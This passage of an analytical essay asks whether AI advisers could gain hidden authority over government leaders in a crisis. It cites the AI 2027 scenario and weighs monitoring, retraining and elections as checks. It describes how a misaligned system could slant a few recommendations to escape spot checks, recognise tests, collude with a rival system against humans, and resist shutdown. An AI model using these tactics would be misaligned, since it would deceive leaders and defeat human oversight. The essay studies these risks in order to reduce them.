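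People are also less likely to want to switch the system off if it acts through advice. They can resist a coup from the moment it begins, but a series of recommendations, each of them defensible, has no comparable starting point. The claim that a machine steers the leader implies that she does not govern, so she will probably deny it, and sincerely. If she withdrew the system, she would invite questions about every order she had signed on its advice.

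The system would not need to slant much of its advice. If it gave its best advice on 98 matters out of 100 and slanted the other two, a leader who checked ten at random would have a 19 percent chance of checking at least one of those two, and might take the slant for an ordinary mistake. If the system could predict which matters she would check, that chance would fall close to zero. Checking a sample therefore works better for catching errors than for catching deliberate slanting, unless someone other than the leader picks the sample after the advice has arrived.

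Christiano expects influence-seeking systems to start out by making themselves useful and looking harmless. One of his examples is a system that makes reasonable policy recommendations so that more people will consult it.

This route is limited, however, because the system could get only what a leader was willing to sign, and it would lose its influence if she lost office or stopped listening. An honest system would also give useful advice and earn a good record, so good behaviour cannot count as a sign of hidden aims. If it did, no evidence could ever clear a system. A better sign would be advice that consistently favoured one side on questions affecting the system itself, such as who should monitor it or whether to buy a competitor's model.

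### The advisers in "AI 2027"

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes this route in detail through the story of an invented company, OpenBrain, and its increasingly capable AI systems. In the story, the president begins to worry in August 2027 that the systems may be flattering him the way people do before they betray him. The company answers that it has tested them extensively. By December, cabinet officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress can talk directly to Agent-5, a system that its predecessor built to gather power and remove threats to that predecessor.

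Within a few months Agent-5 is a trusted adviser to most senior officials, who would find it as hard to work without it as without a laptop. It slants its advice and brokers small favours between politicians. It could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could still switch it off, so it works through the existing government. A few people notice that its advice seems to play down arguments against its own interests, but nobody listens to them. In 2028 it convinces the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and commanders set aside their discomfort with removing people from military decisions. In Beijing, the Chinese systems make the same case about the United States.

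The weapons episode raises a possibility that the six premises leave out, that the system could help create the emergency. This is a more extreme version of an adviser overstating the danger of delay.

A scenario can show that a sequence of events is coherent, but it is not evidence that the events will happen, and every added detail makes the whole story less likely. Agent-5 is also far beyond the best human researchers, which no current system is. Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately kept Agent-5's methods ordinary, and think the story would make sense even if it were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That seems doubtful, because a typical lobbyist competes with many others, and most governments do not end up following one of them on everything.

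The story also has an ending in which the developers succeed in making the AI do what they intend. In a conversation published by Lawfare, the story's creators explain that control then goes to an oversight committee that includes company executives and the president, so the danger comes from people, as in the coups that Forethought describes, instead of from the AI.

### One model advising many governments

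Governments buy AI from a few suppliers, so the same model could advise many of them in the same crisis. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that institutions which depend on shared models may fail together, while separate systems would fail one at a time. Suppose ten governments each have an adviser with a 5 percent chance of a serious fault in a particular crisis. If the faults are independent, the chance that all ten advisers fail is about 1 in 10 trillion. If the advisers run on one model and the same fault affects them all, the chance is 5 percent.

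| | Ten unrelated models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of governments with faulty advice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one has it | 40% | 5% |
| Chance that at least five have it | Less than 0.01% | 5% |

If ten governments share a model, all of them would get faulty advice at once in one crisis out of twenty, which would be nearly impossible if they didn't share one. Sharing doesn't change the average number of governments that get faulty advice, and it makes a crisis in which none of them do more likely. But when one government closes its ports by mistake, the others can send supplies and point out the error. If all ten close their ports, none can help, and each can cite the other nine as proof that it was right. In 2020 Sweden avoided the lockdowns that its neighbours imposed, which let people compare the two approaches. Ten governments with the same adviser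 would be less likely to produce such a comparison.

Christiano thinks a failure too large to recover from would most likely start during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A local shock would put some automated systems in conditions unlike those they were trained on, causing them to fail. Their failures would worsen the disturbance and push more systems into unfamiliar conditions. Because emergencies are unusual, AI advisers would be least reliable during them, which is also when governments would rely on them most.

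The risk would be greater if the model had aims of its own. Copies of it in different capitals could push in the same direction without communicating, since each would reach the same conclusions about what served those aims. If one model advised both sides in a war, it might exaggerate each government's plans to the other, and the precautions each took would seem to confirm what the model had said.

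Ten governments sharing a model would each give it different instructions and secret data, so a fault might appear in only some of their systems. Ten sets of officials are also more likely than one to notice a fault, and one repair would then fix it everywhere. This helps only if governments tell each other about faults, which they may be reluctant to do when the systems handle their secrets. Buying unrelated models is also harder than it looks, because developers train their models on much the same text and copy each other's methods.

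### Whether other checks would catch it

Checking an AI adviser takes time, and leaders have little time in an emergency. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 running ten times faster, lasting 31 hours instead of 13 days. They quote Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations and thought a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. They expect very capable AI advisers to help considerably in such a crisis, but think the speed of human brains and institutions would still slow decisions.

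Leaders sometimes distrust their advisers and replace them, as Trump did with Claude. Claude would have lost its place even if it had been misaligned. The argument therefore requires not only that leaders rely on AI, but that the replacement has similar aims, perhaps because different companies' training methods go wrong in similar ways, or because an older system helped to build the new one, as in AI 2027. Trump's quarrel was also with Anthropic's contract terms, which he could read. A leader would have a harder time spotting slanted advice, and if she replaced every adviser that annoyed her, she would be selecting for systems that avoid annoying her.

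Competing systems might expose each other, as rival ministers do. If five other systems could each see one system's slanted advice, and each had an independent 30 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 83 percent. If they all had the same reason to keep quiet and so acted alike, the chance would stay at 30 percent. In the AI 2027 scenario, only the Chinese system fully understands what Agent-5 is doing, and the two agree to support each other against the humans. Real systems might struggle to make such a bargain, since each would have to trust the other and either could win favour by reporting it. A more practical obstacle to exposure is that competitors seldom see a president's secret conversations with her own adviser.

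A president could also use emergency powers to remove the competitors. In the scenario, the White House considers using the Defense Production Act to take data centres from other American companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 percent. A president might well do this to win a race with China, and in doing so lose several possible sources of warning.

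Retraining has the best record of any check so far. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which took unwanted actions during internal use. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually but not as a sequence. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further, added monitoring of whole action sequences, and then restored limited access. It reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks. In September it also held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over unauthorised behaviour.

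But retraining fixes only the faults that somebody notices, and OpenAI's earlier tests had missed these. Christiano argues that suppressing influence-seeking works only while the people or tools doing it understand more than the system does. Once models understand more than human checkers, developers must automate the checks, and the automated checkers are trained in the same kind of way. One existing method, reading the reasoning that a model writes out while it works, is already becoming less useful. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra model's written reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than such reasoning used to. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that American transparency laws do not cover the incidents of 2026.

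A very capable system might also resist the repair. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a follow-up to AI 2027, explores what might happen if a misaligned system did not accept its developer's decision to shut it down. Governments face a simpler problem now. The Pentagon controlled its own copy of Claude, which protected it from its supplier, Anthropic, but also meant that Anthropic could not have repaired a fault without the Pentagon's help. A leader worried about both interference by the supplier and faults in the system needs a copy that changes only when her own staff install an update, and staff who can test the update quickly.

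An AI system that usually agrees with a leader may be a pure flatterer with no agenda, or it may have aims of its own and agree with her on everything that does not affect them. Officials could tell the two apart by varying the opinion that the questioner seems to hold. A flatterer's answers would follow that opinion on every subject, including whether to replace the system. If the answers followed it on tariffs and hospitals but always opposed outside monitoring of AI, that would be worth investigating. A capable system might recognise the test and behave differently, so a clean result would be weaker evidence than a bad one.

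Elections can remove the leader, and a new one may choose a different AI adviser. Opposition politicians have good reason to look for orders that an AI system drafted, as the Democrats' interest in Trump's Grok records suggests. But elections come only every few years, and a new leader inherits the old one's staff and software. Elections also work best when voters know what went wrong, and if the system had given slanted advice, the leader would be the one explaining the results.

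### When governments need people less

Some dangers of reliance on AI would remain even if no system had aims of its own. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve people reasonably well because citizens vote and because governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and courts, and serve in the police and army, where they can refuse an order. Because no government has ever been without this need, people underestimate how much it protects them.

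AI could make governments depend less on their citizens. If AI systems produced most of the wealth and did most of the state's work, a government would lose less by ignoring its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxpayers. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them, and what the existing law was. This could happen without any AI system seeking power. Governments would adopt AI because it was cheaper and more consistent than officials, did not form factions, and kept them from falling behind other countries.

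Rentier states give the argument only partial support. Norway has large oil revenues but is one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it was already a democracy when it found the oil. This suggests that institutions built before the change can survive it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. The companies' pauses in 2026 were short, but they show that interruptions can happen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that delegation alone is not disempowerment as long as people keep real decision rights and can replace the system.

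The process Kulveit and colleagues describe would also take much longer than most emergencies. A state's tax base does not change in a month, and some crises make a government more dependent on its citizens. A lockdown, for example, works only if millions of people agree to stay at home. But a government that automated its border police during a war might not rehire officers afterwards, which would leave fewer people who could refuse an unlawful order in the next crisis.

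### How the conclusion depends on each premise

The table gives three sets of invented probabilities for one serious crisis. Each figure is the chance that a premise holds if all the premises above it hold.

| Premise | Sceptic | Middle view | Worried view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power concentrates in a few people | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| They rely on AI | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Reliance gives the system real authority | 20% | 50% | 80% |
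| The reliance lasts | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| *All four so far* | *2%* | *16%* | *55%* |
| The system has different aims | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| No other check catches the difference | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| *All six* | *0.002%* | *0.5%* | *16%* |

If any premise is certainly false, the conclusion fails. The sceptic and the worried person differ by a factor of about 28 on the first four premises and 300 on the last two, so more evidence about aims and checks would do the most to settle their disagreement. Evidence about the other premises would still matter, because halving any of the six figures halves the result.

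Multiplying probabilities like this can give a result that is too low or too high. The last two premises are linked, because a system with aims of its own might work against the checks on it. Anyone who estimates them separately without considering this link will get too low a result. Small risks also add up, so at the middle view's 0.5 percent per crisis, the chance of at least one such case in 20 independent crises is about 9 percent. On the other hand, if the same system behaved well in several crises, that would be some evidence that it has no hostile aims, although a system waiting for a better opportunity would also behave well.

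The first four premises describe a serious problem by themselves. If they hold, a leader signs orders whose content comes largely from a system she cannot check, and she keeps doing so after the crisis has passed. Those orders could reflect a supplier's settings, an old database or a quirk of training. In the middle view, 97 percent of the crises in which the first four premises hold involve no hidden aim that escapes the checks, yet the leader has lost real authority in all of them.

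Some measures reduce both risks. If leaders wrote down a provisional view before seeing the system's advice, and this halved the chance that reliance gave the system real authority, the middle view's estimates would fall from 16 percent to 8 and from 0.5 percent to about 0.25. A government could adopt this practice without deciding whether AI systems will ever have aims of their own.
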